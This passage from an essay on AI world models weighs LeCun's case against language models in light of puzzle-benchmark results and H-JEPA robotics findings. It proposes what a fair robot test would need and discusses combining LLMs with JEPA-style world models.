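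This counts against the broad version of LeCun's argument. To solve an unfamiliar game, a system has to learn what its actions do and use that to plan, which is close to his definition of having a world model. OpenAI's system evidently does this well, at least in puzzles. Anyone who invested in AMI because they expected LLMs to stall in 2026 has been wrong so far.

LeCun's narrower claim, about the physical world, still stands. In a puzzle, the same action has the same effect every time the situation repeats, and the player has unlimited time to think. A robot arm has to deal with a wet cup, a worn motor and a camera that can't see behind the box, and it may have half a second to react. A system could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still drop the cup. H-JEPA's 73% doesn't show that AMI's system would avoid that, because the test was also a simulation, and it compared H-JEPA with a single-level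 JEPA and included no LLM-based system.

A fair test would give both kinds of system the same robot, the same amount of robot data and the same time to react, and then put them in rooms neither had seen. It would need to include long tasks, like clearing a table, because RoboJEPA's results reversed as the tasks became harder. It should also measure computing costs, because these matter more to a manufacturer than which theory of intelligence is correct.

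The two approaches may also merge before anyone runs that test. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) reports that a world model Google DeepMind released in October uses the company's Gemini language models to steer its simulations. AMI's researchers have a similar idea. Zhang and colleagues suggest connecting H-JEPA's upper levels to language, so that people could describe a goal in words instead of supplying a picture. An LLM might then turn "clear the table" into a series of smaller goals, and a JEPA might work out how to move the arm for each one.
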